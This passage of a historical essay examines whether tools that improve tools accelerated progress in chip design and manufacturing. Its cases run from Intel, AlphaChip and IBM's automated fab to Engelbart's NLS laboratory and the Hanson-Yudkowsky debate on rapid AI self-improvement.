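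The resulting system turned an RTL description into a finished layout, but only for the control logic, the irregular circuits that decide what the processor does next. Engineers still hand-drew the datapath, which moves numbers and calculates with them. It repeats similar circuits for each bit, so an engineer could make one very compact and fast and then copy it. The software took over the most complex and tedious logic design, and engineers kept the work where their skill helped most. Gelsinger and colleagues don't say what share of the team's hours the control logic had taken.

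On the Pentium, laying out the datapath became the slow part of the design work. Intel's layout designers had a new editor that let them work with symbols, but they kept drawing wires and gates shape by shape. Some basic training and a few extra tools tripled their productivity within weeks. Until then, Intel was in much the same position as companies that bought CASE tools their programmers did not use.

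### Designing the 486 on the 386

Intel used design software before it used its own processors for design work. The 386 went on sale in 1985 and the 486 project began in 1986, but the company moved its design work from mainframes to workstations only late in the 486 project. The engineers wanted to develop the 486 on 386 machines and the Pentium on 486 machines. The 486 came out in 1989, so Intel probably took about three years to adopt the 386 for its own design work.

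Early processors cost far less than mainframes but were much slower, so they became useful for design mainly when engineers could divide the work among many machines. Simulation suited this because each test could run separately. Intel wrote a system called NetBatch that sent tests to engineers' workstations around the world, including those whose users had gone home for the night.

Designing on its own chips does not seem to have given Intel much of an advantage over competitors. Any company could buy computers containing a 386, and IBM ran its simulations on its own workstations. NetBatch was a more distinctive advantage, but it came from having many workstations and good software, and would have worked with another company's processors.

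The tools also spread, because Berkeley gave its programs to everyone and companies such as Cadence and Synopsys sold synthesis software from the 1980s. Intel gradually replaced some of its own tools with commercial ones. Chip companies spent about 2% of their revenue on design software for over 25 years, according to a chapter on the industry published by SemiWiki. Eventually, the firms that wrote most of the design software were different from the firms that designed most of the chips, and a better tool soon reached the whole industry.

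### Whether the loop raised the pace

Intel did not release new generations of processors faster as its design tools improved. The gaps between its main processors, from the 4004 in 1971 to the Pentium in 1993, were three, four, four, three, four and four years. The number of transistors per processor grew by about 45% a year from 1971 to 1982, when engineers did most of the logic design by hand, and by about 33% a year from 1982 to 1993, when software took over much of it.

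Transistor counts, like lines of code, are a poor measure of design work. The 486's memory cache holds 65,536 bits, but its designers could draw the circuit for one bit and copy it. Counting the copies makes later processors look harder to design than they were, so correcting for this would not reveal a hidden acceleration.

People across the chip industry worried that design was falling behind manufacturing. *Out of the Verification Crisis* (Foster, 2021) recounts that in 1997 the industry consortium SEMATECH warned that manufacturing productivity was growing by 40% a year and design productivity by only 20%. *Defining a Decade* (National Research Council, 1997) also gives a figure of about 20% for design. At those rates, after ten years a factory could put 29 times as many transistors on a chip, but each engineer could design only six times as many, so companies would need almost five times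 as many engineers to design a full chip. Engineers call this difference in growth the design productivity gap.

Foster credits better design software and the reuse of existing circuits with averting the crisis. But Kahng and Koushanfar report in *Evolving EDA Beyond its E-Roots* that part of the gap remained. Each new manufacturing generation let engineers fit twice as many transistors into the same area, but the density of leading products increased only 1.6-fold. Over five generations, that amounts to about a tenfold increase instead of a 32-fold one.

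The industry also estimated what chip design would have cost without new tools. ITRS's *Design* (2001), part of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, puts the cost of designing a chip for a handheld device at about $15 million, and estimates that it would have been $342 million without the improvements in design methods since 1993. ITRS's *Design* (2011) gives $25.7 million for the hardware design of a more complex chip, and $7.7 billion without the improvements.

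These figures are less informative than they look. The second estimate, $7.7 billion, is the roadmap's productivity estimate expressed in dollars. It is 300 times the actual cost, and the roadmap also estimates that designers' productivity grew 300-fold, from 4,000 gates a year in 1990 to 1.2 million in 2011. Companies would have made simpler phone chips rather than pay billions to design one. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) reports complaints that the roadmap's cost chart relied on one company's data for a single design. A Japanese group's estimate of productivity in 1999 was 6 to 12 times higher than the roadmap's.

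The roadmap's list of improvements is more useful because it separates the sources of the gain.

| Source of the gain, 1990–2011 | Increase in designers' productivity |
|---|---|
| Reusing blocks of existing circuits | 18 times |
| Better software for design and checking | 5 times |
| Putting many identical processors on one chip | 2 times |
| Engineers who can do every step for a block | 1.6 times |

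These factors multiply to the 300-fold increase. On this estimate, software accounted for a fivefold gain over 21 years, or about 8% a year, and engineers gained much more by reusing designs. The split between software and reuse is rough, because engineers need good software to fit an old block into a new chip. The list also starts in 1990, after logic synthesis had come into use, so it leaves out one of the largest gains from automation.

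### Running to keep up

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at how much research the industry needed to maintain Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip manufacturing equipment, and divided it by the wages of highly educated workers to estimate the number of researchers it could pay for. By 2014 that number was 18 times as high as in 1971. Their framework is simple:

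growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

The growth rate stayed at about 35% a year. If the number of researchers rose 18-fold, the average researcher must have contributed an eighteenth as much to that growth. Other ways of counting the industry's spending give an 8-fold to 26-fold increase.

Much of this research concerned manufacturing, so the result does not measure the productivity of chip designers. It is still relevant to the feedback loop, because it shows that the problems became harder faster than better tools could make up for. Researchers in 2014 had much better computers and software than those in 1971, yet the industry needed far more researchers to keep growth at the same rate.

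Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating constant exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, one more doubling adds over 30 million times as many transistors as the first, so needing more people to achieve it is unsurprising. On this view, researchers became vastly more productive. Both descriptions fit the same data, but the claim about pace depends on the growth rate, which did not rise.

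Large gains from tools can leave the pace of chip design unchanged. Suppose each generation of a processor has four times as many transistors as the last, and better tools let each engineer design three times as many. The company then needs a third more engineers each generation to finish in the same time. After five generations, each engineer is 243 times as productive, but the team has to be more than four times as large to keep to the old schedule. The company could use the tools to design a chip of the original size very quickly, but few customers would want it.

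Simulation has the same problem. If a new chip has twice as many gates, simulating one clock cycle takes about twice as much computing. If engineers also need to test twice as many cycles, the total is about four times as much. Even with computers that are twice as fast, the company needs twice as many of them to finish in the same time.

Without this loop, in which better chips made faster computers for designing the next chips, progress would probably have slowed badly. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, worried that factories might soon be able to make chips too complex for engineers to design. Design software and faster computers helped engineers keep up. But smaller transistors came from the factories and their equipment, which had their own limits, and better design software could not produce a new manufacturing process by itself.

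### How checking became the bottleneck

As software took over more of the design work, engineers spent a growing share of their time looking for mistakes. By 2001, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors reported that microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers as design engineers. Ten years later, it called verification a bottleneck that had reached crisis proportions. At Intel, simulating register-transfer level (RTL) descriptions took more than 80% of the computing used for design.

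Verification is hard to automate completely because a chip can be in so many states. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has 2^128 possible input pairs. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take over 10^22 years, so engineers have to choose which ones to try. In the 1990s, Intel's tests missed a flaw that made the Pentium give slightly wrong answers to a few divisions, and the mistake became a business crisis.

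Mathematical proof can cover every case at once, and it worked well for some jobs. On the Pentium, Gadi Singer of Intel developed a way to translate hand-drawn circuits back into logical expressions and prove that they matched the RTL description. Intel no longer had to write tests for that step. But this kind of proof compares two versions of a design, and both can contain the same mistake. Intel also used proofs to check particular properties of a chip, but it still relied mainly on simulation to test whether the whole processor worked.

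A simulated chip also runs very slowly. In 2000, IBM could simulate about a billion clock cycles of a large multiprocessor system over a weekend by spreading the tests across its workstations. A one-gigahertz processor completes a billion cycles in a second.

Missing a mistake is expensive because the factory has to make new masks and chips after engineers correct the design. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed people working on chip projects and found that only 5% said their first chips were good enough for production, down from 14.4% two years earlier. Harry Foster, who presents the results, warns against attributing the fall to any one cause. Many of the chips combined several kinds of processor with their own software and had to meet more safety and security requirements. The survey's executive summary, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*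 (2026), reports that verification took about half of project time and that most projects were late.

Siemens sells verification software, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem. Many of the survey's participants also worked on processors and AI chips, which are unusually difficult. Still, if verification takes half of a project and nothing speeds it up, even instant design could make the project at most twice as fast.

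### Google's AlphaChip

Google makes both AI models and the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) it uses to train and run them. It has used AI for one step of TPU design, placing large blocks such as memories. Its system, AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a higher score.

AlphaChip places the large components on a grid one at a time. A conventional program then arranges the small gates around them, and a formula scores the result on estimated wire length and on how crowded the gates and wires are. The developers first train the system on other chip blocks so that it can apply what it learned to a new one. On one public test design, an untrained version needed 48 hours to approach the quality that a trained version could reach in six.

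Google put AlphaChip into production quickly. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists the number of AlphaChip layouts in each TPU design and the date Google sent the design to the factory.

| Chip | Date | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium | October 2022 | 25 |

The first date is only four months after the researchers released a preprint about the method. But even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the usual measures, the researchers had to work for a long time to win the trust of the TPU team, whose chip designers had to avoid unnecessary risks. Working at the same company gave the researchers access to real chips, but they still met the reluctance that Intel's software engineers had met thirty years earlier.

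Google says that AlphaChip placed a growing proportion of blocks in each generation, but the counts alone don't show that proportion or how much sooner each chip was ready. The three designs went to the factory at 13-month intervals, while the number of AlphaChip layouts rose from 10 to 25. Three dates are too few to show whether AlphaChip shortened design time, and each TPU may have been harder to design than the last.

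Researchers dispute whether AlphaChip is better than older methods. The 2021 *Nature* paper reported that it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in under six hours. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) found that AlphaChip did worse in tests, and used far more computing, than human experts and a well-designed version of simulated annealing, the method TimberWolf used in the 1980s.

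Goldie and colleagues, who developed AlphaChip, objected to an earlier version of these tests. They said the testers had not first trained the system on other blocks, had used one-twentieth as many programs to collect its experience, had stopped training too early, and had tested it on outdated types of chip. They also reported a blind comparison at Google in 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. Against another, it won on 15, lost on one and tied on four. Licence terms prevented them from publishing the details.

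Cheng and colleagues then repeated their work with a version that Google had already trained, about ten times as many experience collectors, twice as many rounds of training and newer types of chip. Simulated annealing and the human experts still did better. This answers most of the earlier objections, though the researchers had only half as many collectors as Google had used. They argue that having fewer collectors slows the training without making the result worse. They also report that, as of November 2025, Google had not released all the data and code for the original paper, so nobody outside the company could fully reproduce it.

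Igor Markov, a chip design researcher and critic of AlphaChip, suggested that Google might be using the tool for its TPUs despite worse layouts, to support the research paper. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the efficiency of a multi-billion-dollar chip programme matters far more to Google than a paper does. That is a good reason to think the layouts were at least acceptable, but it does not show that simulated annealing would have done worse on the same blocks. Markov had worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, so both sides had something at stake.

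AlphaChip is a clear case of an AI developer using AI early in its own production work. But it handled one step of chip design that software had been doing since the 1980s, and the public tests do not confirm that AI does it better.

### AI in commercial design tools

Chip companies without their own AI laboratories can buy similar tools, such as Synopsys's DSO.ai, which searches many possible design choices and settings for a better result. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that customers have used it on more than 100 chips sent for production. Synopsys claims productivity gains of more than three times and cuts in power use of up to 25%, but these figures don't show how much of a whole chip project became faster.

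Newer tools use AI agents, which can plan and carry out several tasks in a row. Markov sees promise in agents that supervise the design process, for instance by recognising that a long computing job will fail and restarting it with different settings. Engineers also often explain in ordinary language how to lay out the wires that supply a chip with power, and someone then has to turn the explanation into precise instructions. Markov says AI can cut that step from a couple of days to a couple of hours, though a person still has to check the result.

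Engineers also decide what the software should aim for. Markov warns that if they ask for the best possible chip without defining "best", they will keep having to correct results that meet the request in unintended ways. Sagar Karandikar, a researcher at Berkeley, found a similar division of labour when using a system built on Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to design rules for managing a processor's cache. People supplied the main ideas and guided the system, which worked out the details.

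Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of its 604 survey participants had gone beyond trials of AI, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into their verification work. The survey question counted older machine learning and optimisation methods as AI, so the 82.8% figure overstates the use of recent models. Participants most often used AI to find the causes of errors, write tests and analyse what the tests had covered. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, poor or missing data, and doubts about whether they could trust and explain its answers.

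A shortage of training data may be a lasting problem. The commentator Zalcberg points out in *AI tools* that programmers have published billions of lines of source code, while chip companies keep nearly all of their RTL descriptions secret. Models therefore have far fewer examples of hardware design than of software to learn from. A large chip company could train a model on its own past designs, but a company that sells design software or AI models would need its customers' permission to train on their designs.

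The new tools also need a lot of computing power. In the trade publication EE Times, Razdan (2026) describes a "productivity paradox" in which efficiency gains increasingly depend on spending more on computers. Chip designers have faced this trade-off since the 1980s, when Intel's engineers found that TimberWolf produced better layouts the longer it ran on the IBM mainframe.

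## Making chips: factories and assembly lines

Good chip designers were scarce and expensive, so chip companies wrote or bought software to help the ones they had. But they could move assembly to countries with low wages, and from the early 1960s until the mid-1970s many American chipmakers did this and kept doing the work by hand.

Chip production has two main stages, fabrication and assembly. Fabrication takes place on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds hundreds of chips. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a circuit pattern onto it and etch the pattern into the surface. They then add impurities or metal and repeat the cycle for each layer of the circuit. In assembly, workers cut the wafer into separate chips, attach each one to a metal frame, connect it to the frame with fine wires (a step called wire bonding) and seal it in a package.

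Assembly needs far more labour per chip than processing the wafer. An etching bath treats every chip on the wafer at once, but somebody has to attach each wire separately. A wafer with 500 transistors, each with two wires, goes through the bath once and then needs 1,000 wires attached.

Companies could carry out the two stages on different continents because chips are worth so much for their weight. *The Internationalization of Industry* (Grunwald and Flamm, 1981) reports that semiconductors had the highest value for their weight in a sample of 155 American industries in 1963.

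### Fairchild in Hong Kong

Fairchild Semiconductor, a California company, was probably the first American chipmaker to assemble its products overseas. Its co-founder Robert Noyce had invested in a small radio factory in Hong Kong and knew how low wages were there. Sporck (2015), in *National Semiconductor Oral History*, recalls that Noyce suggested Hong Kong when Fairchild was setting up an assembly plant in Maine. Fairchild told the Hong Kong authorities in a memorandum that it opened its first plant there in December 1962. The trade magazine *Electronics* (1965) puts the start of production in late 1963.

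Women in Hong Kong's electronics factories earned about $1 a day at first and $1.13 later, according to Electronics. For an eight-hour day, that is 12 to 14 cents an hour, close to the 12 cents in TechInsights' *Going Off-Shore*. The American wage is less certain. The Fab's *Transistor Girls*, an unsigned history, gives $2.50 an hour for assembly workers near San Francisco, about 20 times as much. But Charles Sporck, who ran Fairchild's manufacturing, expected to pay a tenth of American wages, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Person Who Shifted the Semiconductor Manufacturing Supply Chain*.

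Automatic machines in America could hardly compete with Hong Kong wages. Ed Pausa, who took over the Hong Kong plant at the end of 1964, recalls in SEMI's *Oral History of Clements E. (Ed) Pausa* (2012) that workers in the early 1960s bonded fewer than 100 transistors an hour. At 100 an hour, bonding one transistor cost 2.5 cents in wages at the American rate of $2.50 an hour, and about an eighth of a cent in Hong Kong. To match that, an American worker with an automatic machine would have had to bond 2,000 an hour, even without counting the cost of the machine. Manual bonding machines cost only about $1,500 each, according to the equipment maker Scott Kulicke in SEMI's *Oral History of C. Scott Kulicke* (2012).

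Pausa found that workers in Hong Kong produced about as much per hour as those in the United States. He recounts in the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Oral History Panel* (2007) that the plant grew from about 1,200 employees when he arrived to 5,000 by the end of 1966. Local rules kept women off the night shift, so at most 500 people worked it, and Fairchild applied for an exemption.

Larger companies in Japan and the American Southwest were building automated assembly lines at the time, according to TechInsights, and Fairchild wanted a method that needed less capital. Texas Instruments and Motorola later opened assembly plants in Asia too. The Fab claims that the move to Asia slowed research on automatic assembly for a decade. That is plausible, but The Fab gives no figures for research spending.

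### IBM's circuit modules

IBM chose to automate production. Its computers before the System/360 each used thousands of circuit cards, which automated machines made in large numbers, according to *Examining a technology sample kit* (2021). For the System/360, a family of mainframes introduced in 1964, IBM switched to small ceramic modules that carried bare transistor chips. Engineers under William Harding, the IBM manager responsible for the production equipment, built machines to handle the tiny chips in bulk for testing and sorting. By 1964 a new plant at East Fishkill, New York, was making the modules.

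IBM had also designed the modules to suit the machines. The transistor chips had small metal balls instead of wires, so a machine could place the chips on the ceramic and a furnace could solder all the joints at once.

IBM could justify this expense because it used the modules in a whole family of its own computers and decided when the design would change. It also bought chips on a huge scale. Grunwald and Flamm write that in the early 1960s IBM was probably the largest single customer of every American semiconductor company. Fairchild's Hong Kong plant, by contrast, made cheap transistors for radios and other consumer goods, and had to compete on price. Because IBM sold computers rather than chipmaking machines, its equipment was an example of user innovation.

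### Automatic wire bonding

Wire bonding was hard to automate because chips did not all sit in exactly the same position on their frames. A worker looking through a microscope could see the contacts and aim the wire. An automatic bonder needed a camera and a program that compared the image with a stored pattern, calculated how far the chip had shifted or turned, and corrected the aim.

The Japanese electronics company Hitachi, which made its own chips, began using an automatic wire bonder for transistors in 1973. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Automatic Wire Bonder (Hitachi and Shinkawa)* describes it as the first of its kind in the world. The equipment maker Shinkawa started selling automatic bonders in 1977, and Hitachi's technology passed to Shinkawa and other suppliers. Hitachi had therefore used its machine for about four years before other chipmakers could buy one from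 Shinkawa.

In the United States, Kulicke's company, Kulicke & Soffa, developed its first automatic bonder in the mid-1970s. Kulicke told SEMI that the microprocessor had made the machine possible, because a few lines of code could replace mechanisms that had taken toolmakers months to build. Pausa, who had moved to the chipmaker National Semiconductor, also told SEMI that assembly had little automation until equipment makers began using microprocessors.

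This was a feedback loop, since chips were helping to make chips only a few years after Intel sold its first microprocessor in 1971. But equipment makers bought the microprocessors and sold the finished bonders to any chipmaker that wanted them, so the company that made the microprocessors gained no particular lead.

National opened about one assembly plant a year in the early 1970s. Pausa recalled that after automation, output per employee rose so steeply that the company needed fewer people and closed or sold some plants in the mid-1980s. He gave no figures for the increase. In about 1984, a decade after the first automatic bonders, more than half of National's employees still worked in assembly and testing.

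As late as 1983, the US Office of Technology Assessment wrote in *Manufacturing* that people were far better than machines at recognising patterns. That was true in general, but a bonding machine only had to find one known pattern under fixed lighting.

### A chip in a day

In 1970 Harding set out to automate fabrication. He wanted a line that would turn a blank wafer into finished memory chips in one day, so that designers could test a new circuit the day after they submitted it. IBM called the effort Project SWIFT.

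The existing line took more than a month to process a wafer, although machines worked on the wafer for less than 48 hours, which is less than 7% of a 30-day month. It spent the rest of the time waiting for the next step, so even infinitely fast machines would have saved less than two days.

Harding's team concentrated on reducing the time wafers spent waiting. Wafers that moved promptly to the next step needed less chemical cleaning, which, along with other changes, cut the processing time to under 15 hours. The engineers grouped the machines into five enclosed sections and built a small monorail to carry wafers between the sections and the machines that exposed the patterns. A computer tracked every wafer. Only aligning the wafer with the pattern before each exposure still needed a skilled operator.

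IBM ran the line five times between mid-1974 and early 1975. Wafers took about 20 hours on average, and the share of good chips eventually matched the conventional line's best. The line processed 58 wafers a day, 83% of what its designers had planned. Breakdowns were its main weakness, and the longest run lasted 12 days. *The first automated semiconductor manufacturing system in the industry* (Wu, 1988) describes it as the first of its kind in the world. The paper is an old internal report that IBM made public more than a decade after the line stopped.

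IBM's headquarters also required the team to use the company's new factory computer, the System/7, because customers might otherwise wonder why IBM wasn't using it. The engineers had already designed their own controller. They ended up using four of their own controllers and one System/7, and both kinds worked well. IBM used its own computer here to help sales, and the line gained nothing from it.

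By the end of 1973, IBM headquarters was convinced that full automation could work, and it planned a larger line to make chips for its next generation of computers. It cancelled those computers in 1975, which left the larger line without a purpose. Some of the equipment went into another fast line at East Fishkill. IBM had taken four years to build a working line, but it did not make one-day production routine.

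### Computers in ordinary factories

*AI in the Semiconductor Industry* (Hutcheson, 2025) recounts that chipmakers were using computers to help control production in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The programs scheduled work, diagnosed faults and searched for ways to raise the share of working chips. By the late 1980s, some could make decisions with little human involvement.

The chipmaker AMD was the first to use such programs across a whole factory, in Austin, Texas. Its head of manufacturing kept computers out of the other production lines, and Hutcheson calls this a perfect test. The Austin factory came to produce more than all of AMD's Silicon Valley factories combined, which AMD soon closed. But factories also differ in age, equipment and products, so the computers may not explain the whole difference. Even now, Hutcheson finds hardly any chipmakers replacing engineers with AI.

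In 2002, about 27 years after SWIFT's last run, IBM opened a $2.5 billion fabrication line at East Fishkill. In Automation World's *Making Every Chip Count*, an IBM engineer said it was the first fully automated line in which the system determined what to make next and how. The line could run with nobody present, but eWeek's *IBMs Chip Plant Elevates Automation* reports that wafers took a month or longer to pass through it.

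Newer chips take longer to make partly because they have many more layers, but each layer also takes longer. SWIFT needed about five hours per layer, while the industry now averages 36 hours and the fastest factories need 19. A company that has spent billions on machines wants to keep them busy, so it lets wafers queue in front of them. IBM's plant could start 525 wafers a day. If each took 30 days, about 15,750 wafers would be in the factory at any time, most of them waiting. Automation reduced the labour but did not make new chips arrive sooner.

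### Who invented the equipment

In research first published in 1977, Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined 60 innovations in making silicon chips and assembling circuit boards. Of these, 49 required new equipment. He credited each piece of equipment to whoever first developed it to the point of use in commercial production. Users had developed 29 of the 43 pieces whose origin he could establish, or 67%. For chipmaking alone, the share was 20 of 28, or 71%.

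| Chipmaking equipment | Developed by users | Developed jointly | Developed by equipment makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First equipment for a production step | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Major improvements | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Minor improvements | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The users in this table were firms that needed the equipment to make chips, much as gunmakers had needed better lathes. Kulicke recalled that his company's competitor was often a chipmaker's own workshop. In the 24 cases where von Hippel could measure the delay, an equipment maker began selling the invention about 2.7 years, on average, after the user had developed it, which gave the inventing firm a short head start.

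Von Hippel included only innovations that nearly all producers adopted within a few years. That criterion would exclude SWIFT, as well as any machine that a chipmaker built and then abandoned. His study shows where successful equipment came from, but not how often chipmakers tried to automate or how much of their work they automated.

### Hiring or automating

Low wages delayed automation only until the machines were good enough. Machines that inserted components into circuit boards eventually became cheaper than hand assembly even where wages were low, according to the World Bank's *International Competition in Printed Circuit Board Assembly*. As components shrank, they also became very difficult to place accurately by hand.

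Unsteady demand favoured hiring workers over buying machines. Pausa said that in a slump, a plant with 3,000 or 4,000 workers might lay off 1,000 and hire another 1,000 a year later. A company can't return its machines in the same way, which is also why American machine tool builders hesitated to buy numerically controlled machines.

Automation was most worthwhile when a company made large numbers of a few products that seldom changed. In the late 1970s National Semiconductor introduced a system that connected standard logic chips with metal tape instead of separate wires. It worked very well for about ten years, until wire bonders, the machines that attach separate wires, caught up. Other companies had trouble applying the system. IBM's modules had similar advantages because they were a standard part for a family of computers.

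Automation was more attractive in chip design than in assembly because designers were expensive and they produced information. Once Intel had a working synthesis program, the company could copy it for every engineer at almost no cost, and simulation could catch many mistakes before the factory made anything. To automate assembly, National had to buy hundreds of bonders, and Pausa recalled that new equipment sometimes took months to work properly.

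AI research resembles chip design in both respects, because researchers' salaries are high and a company can copy a model as easily as any other program. But each copy needs expensive chips to run, so adding automated researchers is partly like adding bonders.

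## Engelbart's laboratory and the debate over tools that improve tools

Most of the companies in the earlier cases automated their work to save labour or to cope with more complicated products, and any feedback loop was a by-product. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, set out to create such a feedback loop. From 1963 his laboratory made computer tools for writing, planning and programming, and its staff used them to make better tools, a strategy Engelbart called bootstrapping. In 2008 the laboratory became a central example in a debate about whether AI could improve itself very quickly.

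### The 1962 plan

Engelbart began planning in 1959 and described his programme in a 1962 report for the US Air Force. He wanted to "augment human intellect", which meant helping people to understand and solve complex problems. The report includes an imaginary demonstration by a man called Joe, who edits text on a screen and links each statement in an argument to the statements it depends on. Joe estimates that three people using the system together are perhaps ten times as effective as three without it. This figure was a hope and could not be tested, because nobody had built such a system.

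Engelbart proposed helping computer programmers first. A computer could already process the material they worked on, and anyone could check whether a finished program ran. Programmers were also used to computers, so new methods would seem less strange to them than to other people. The research also needed a lot of programming, so a tool that helped programmers would speed it up.

Engelbart recommended giving four to six people the job of getting better at that same job. They would build quick, rough tools first and use them to build the harder ones. Later, one group would keep improving the researchers' own tools while another turned the results into systems for everyone else. The Doug Engelbart Institute describes the same priority more broadly, as raising the competence of the people who design and introduce new tools and practices.

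Engelbart had originally wanted to run controlled experiments from the start, but by 1962 he thought real gains would be obvious without them. If nobody could see any after a year or so, he thought the group should start measuring more carefully. This approach saved time, but it was unlikely to produce good figures for how much the tools sped up the work.

### What the laboratory made and used

The laboratory's main sponsor was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funded research for the US defence department. The laboratory's main product was the oN-Line System (NLS). Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, describe a single system in which people could write, edit, run programs and schedule their work. Users pointed at the screen with a mouse, which the laboratory had invented, and typed short commands on a five-key keyset. They could also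 link documents, as web pages are linked now.

*A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) reports that the staff shared one computer with about 65,000 words of main memory (roughly 200 kilobytes) and a 96-megabyte disk. They built NLS with compilers and a program that generates compilers, so they also benefited from tools other programmers had developed over the previous decade.

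Engelbart demonstrated NLS to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco on 9 December 1968. In *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, Irby recalls being "completely blown away" by the 90-minute session. He sought out Bill English, who seemed to run the technical side, and offered to help. He later joined the laboratory, which had about 30 staff by 1969.

The makers of NLS were clearly its first users, and they demonstrated it about five years after their first funding. It is less clear how much of their own work it took over. NLS made editing, filing and finding documents much easier, but people still decided what to build and worked out how to build it. In 1969 David Evans, a student of Engelbart's, complained that NLS helped only a person working alone. The laboratory then added electronic mail and the Journal, a permanent, searchable store of documents and messages.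 Staff were using both regularly by 1970 or 1971, and the Journal collected more than 30,000 entries in five years.

### Why the laboratory shrank

In 1967 Engelbart volunteered to run an information centre for the ARPANET, the computer network that ARPA was planning. He saw the network's users as the next group to take part in bootstrapping. Most of them just wanted a library, and some saw little need for the centre. Simpler mail programs were available, so NLS mail never caught on outside the laboratory.

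Richard Watson, who worked at Engelbart's laboratory, wrote in 1973 that the staff often understood the network's needs in terms of NLS and sometimes failed to meet them as a result. Years of using NLS had helped the staff fit it to their own work, but not to anyone else's. The argument that makers have an advantage leaves out this drawback. A maker that also has to sell its tool may need to choose between improving it for itself and improving it for customers.

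In 1970 and 1971 English and several other experienced staff left for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). In 1972 Engelbart divided the remaining staff into discussion groups that had to meet for at least two hours a week. People used the meetings to complain about unclear goals and about his leadership. Some then took a commercial self-improvement course, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee. Bardini and Friedewald see these events as the beginning of the laboratory's collapse, though their account of the course relies heavily on a lightly fictionalised memoir.

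ARPA stopped funding the project in 1974, and SRI sold it to the computer services company Tymshare in 1977. By then PARC had redesigned Engelbart's system to be easier to learn, keeping the mouse but replacing the keyset with an ordinary keyboard. Apple and Microsoft later brought similar designs to a mass market. As at Brown and Sharpe, departing staff carried much of the benefit of Engelbart's ideas to other firms.

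The laboratory is a poor test of how far bootstrapping can go, because it lost its staff and funding after only a few rounds of improvement. But if NLS had made the staff several times as productive as other programmers, its sponsors would probably have noticed. Instead, Watson reported in 1972 that people elsewhere on the network regarded the laboratory as something of a joke.

### Hanson's UberTool

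In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project might improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts from the debate.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks investors for money. He wrote that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. These links can form a cycle, as when better computers help engineers write better design software, which helps them design better computers. UberTool claims to have found a set of tools with short cycles and strong links. It says it will keep its improvements secret and use them only to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

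Hanson asked what it would take to believe such a plan. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement happen but usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Of the people Hanson knew of, Engelbart had come closest to trying to use tools that improve tools in this way, though he never expected to take over the world. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computer tools could improve one another, knew a lot about what they would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Yet the team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argues in *Friendly Teams* (2008) that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that traveling forward in time to see a demonstration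 of modern tools would have helped Engelbart much.

A hypothetical example shows how much the size of the user community could matter. Suppose a tool needs 3,000 small corrections, and each user finds two a year that nobody else has found. Thirty users in a laboratory would take 50 years to find them all, while 3,000 users of a product would take six months. A company that kept its tool secret would give up most of that help.

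Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead tends to be larger when competitors have very different resources, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller when firms buy from one another, share technical standards or can learn what their rivals are doing. He thought information had leaked much more easily during the spread of farming and industry than in earlier transitions, and that this was a good sign for the future.

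### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed at UberTool's plan, but he thought the human brain was the main reason. NLS helped people record and rearrange their ideas, but their brains still had to do the hard work of coming up with them. If Engelbart expected to make writers 20% more productive, but had overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be only 2%.

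A small laboratory also gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates 1% of the progress it relies on, making its staff 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. The other 99% depends on people who don't have the tool. Yudkowsky contrasted this with an imaginary mouse that raised Engelbart's IQ by one point with every click. That mouse would have improved the mind inventing the next tool, as an AI might if it could rewrite its own methods of thinking.

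Hanson asked why only changes to the mind should count as "recursive", Yudkowsky's word for a process that improves its own ability to improve. He argued that many earlier innovations had also widened the range of things people could improve. He also doubted that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than one in the 1950s. Yudkowsky answered that the relevant gain was the part that went into making better tools, and that most office work contributed nothing to that.

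Yudkowsky used compilers as an example of a self-improvement loop that stops. As in the earlier example, a compiler that recompiles itself normally gets faster only once. He added that a compiler could gain more than once if it searched for optimisations until it ran out of time, because a faster version would get further in the same time. If the first round makes the compiler 20% faster, the second might bring the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, but the total would never exceed 25%.

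### When the gains level off and when they grow

In that example, each round adds a fifth as much as the round before. More generally, if the first round adds g and each later round adds k times as much as the previous one, the total after n rounds is

G = g(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹).

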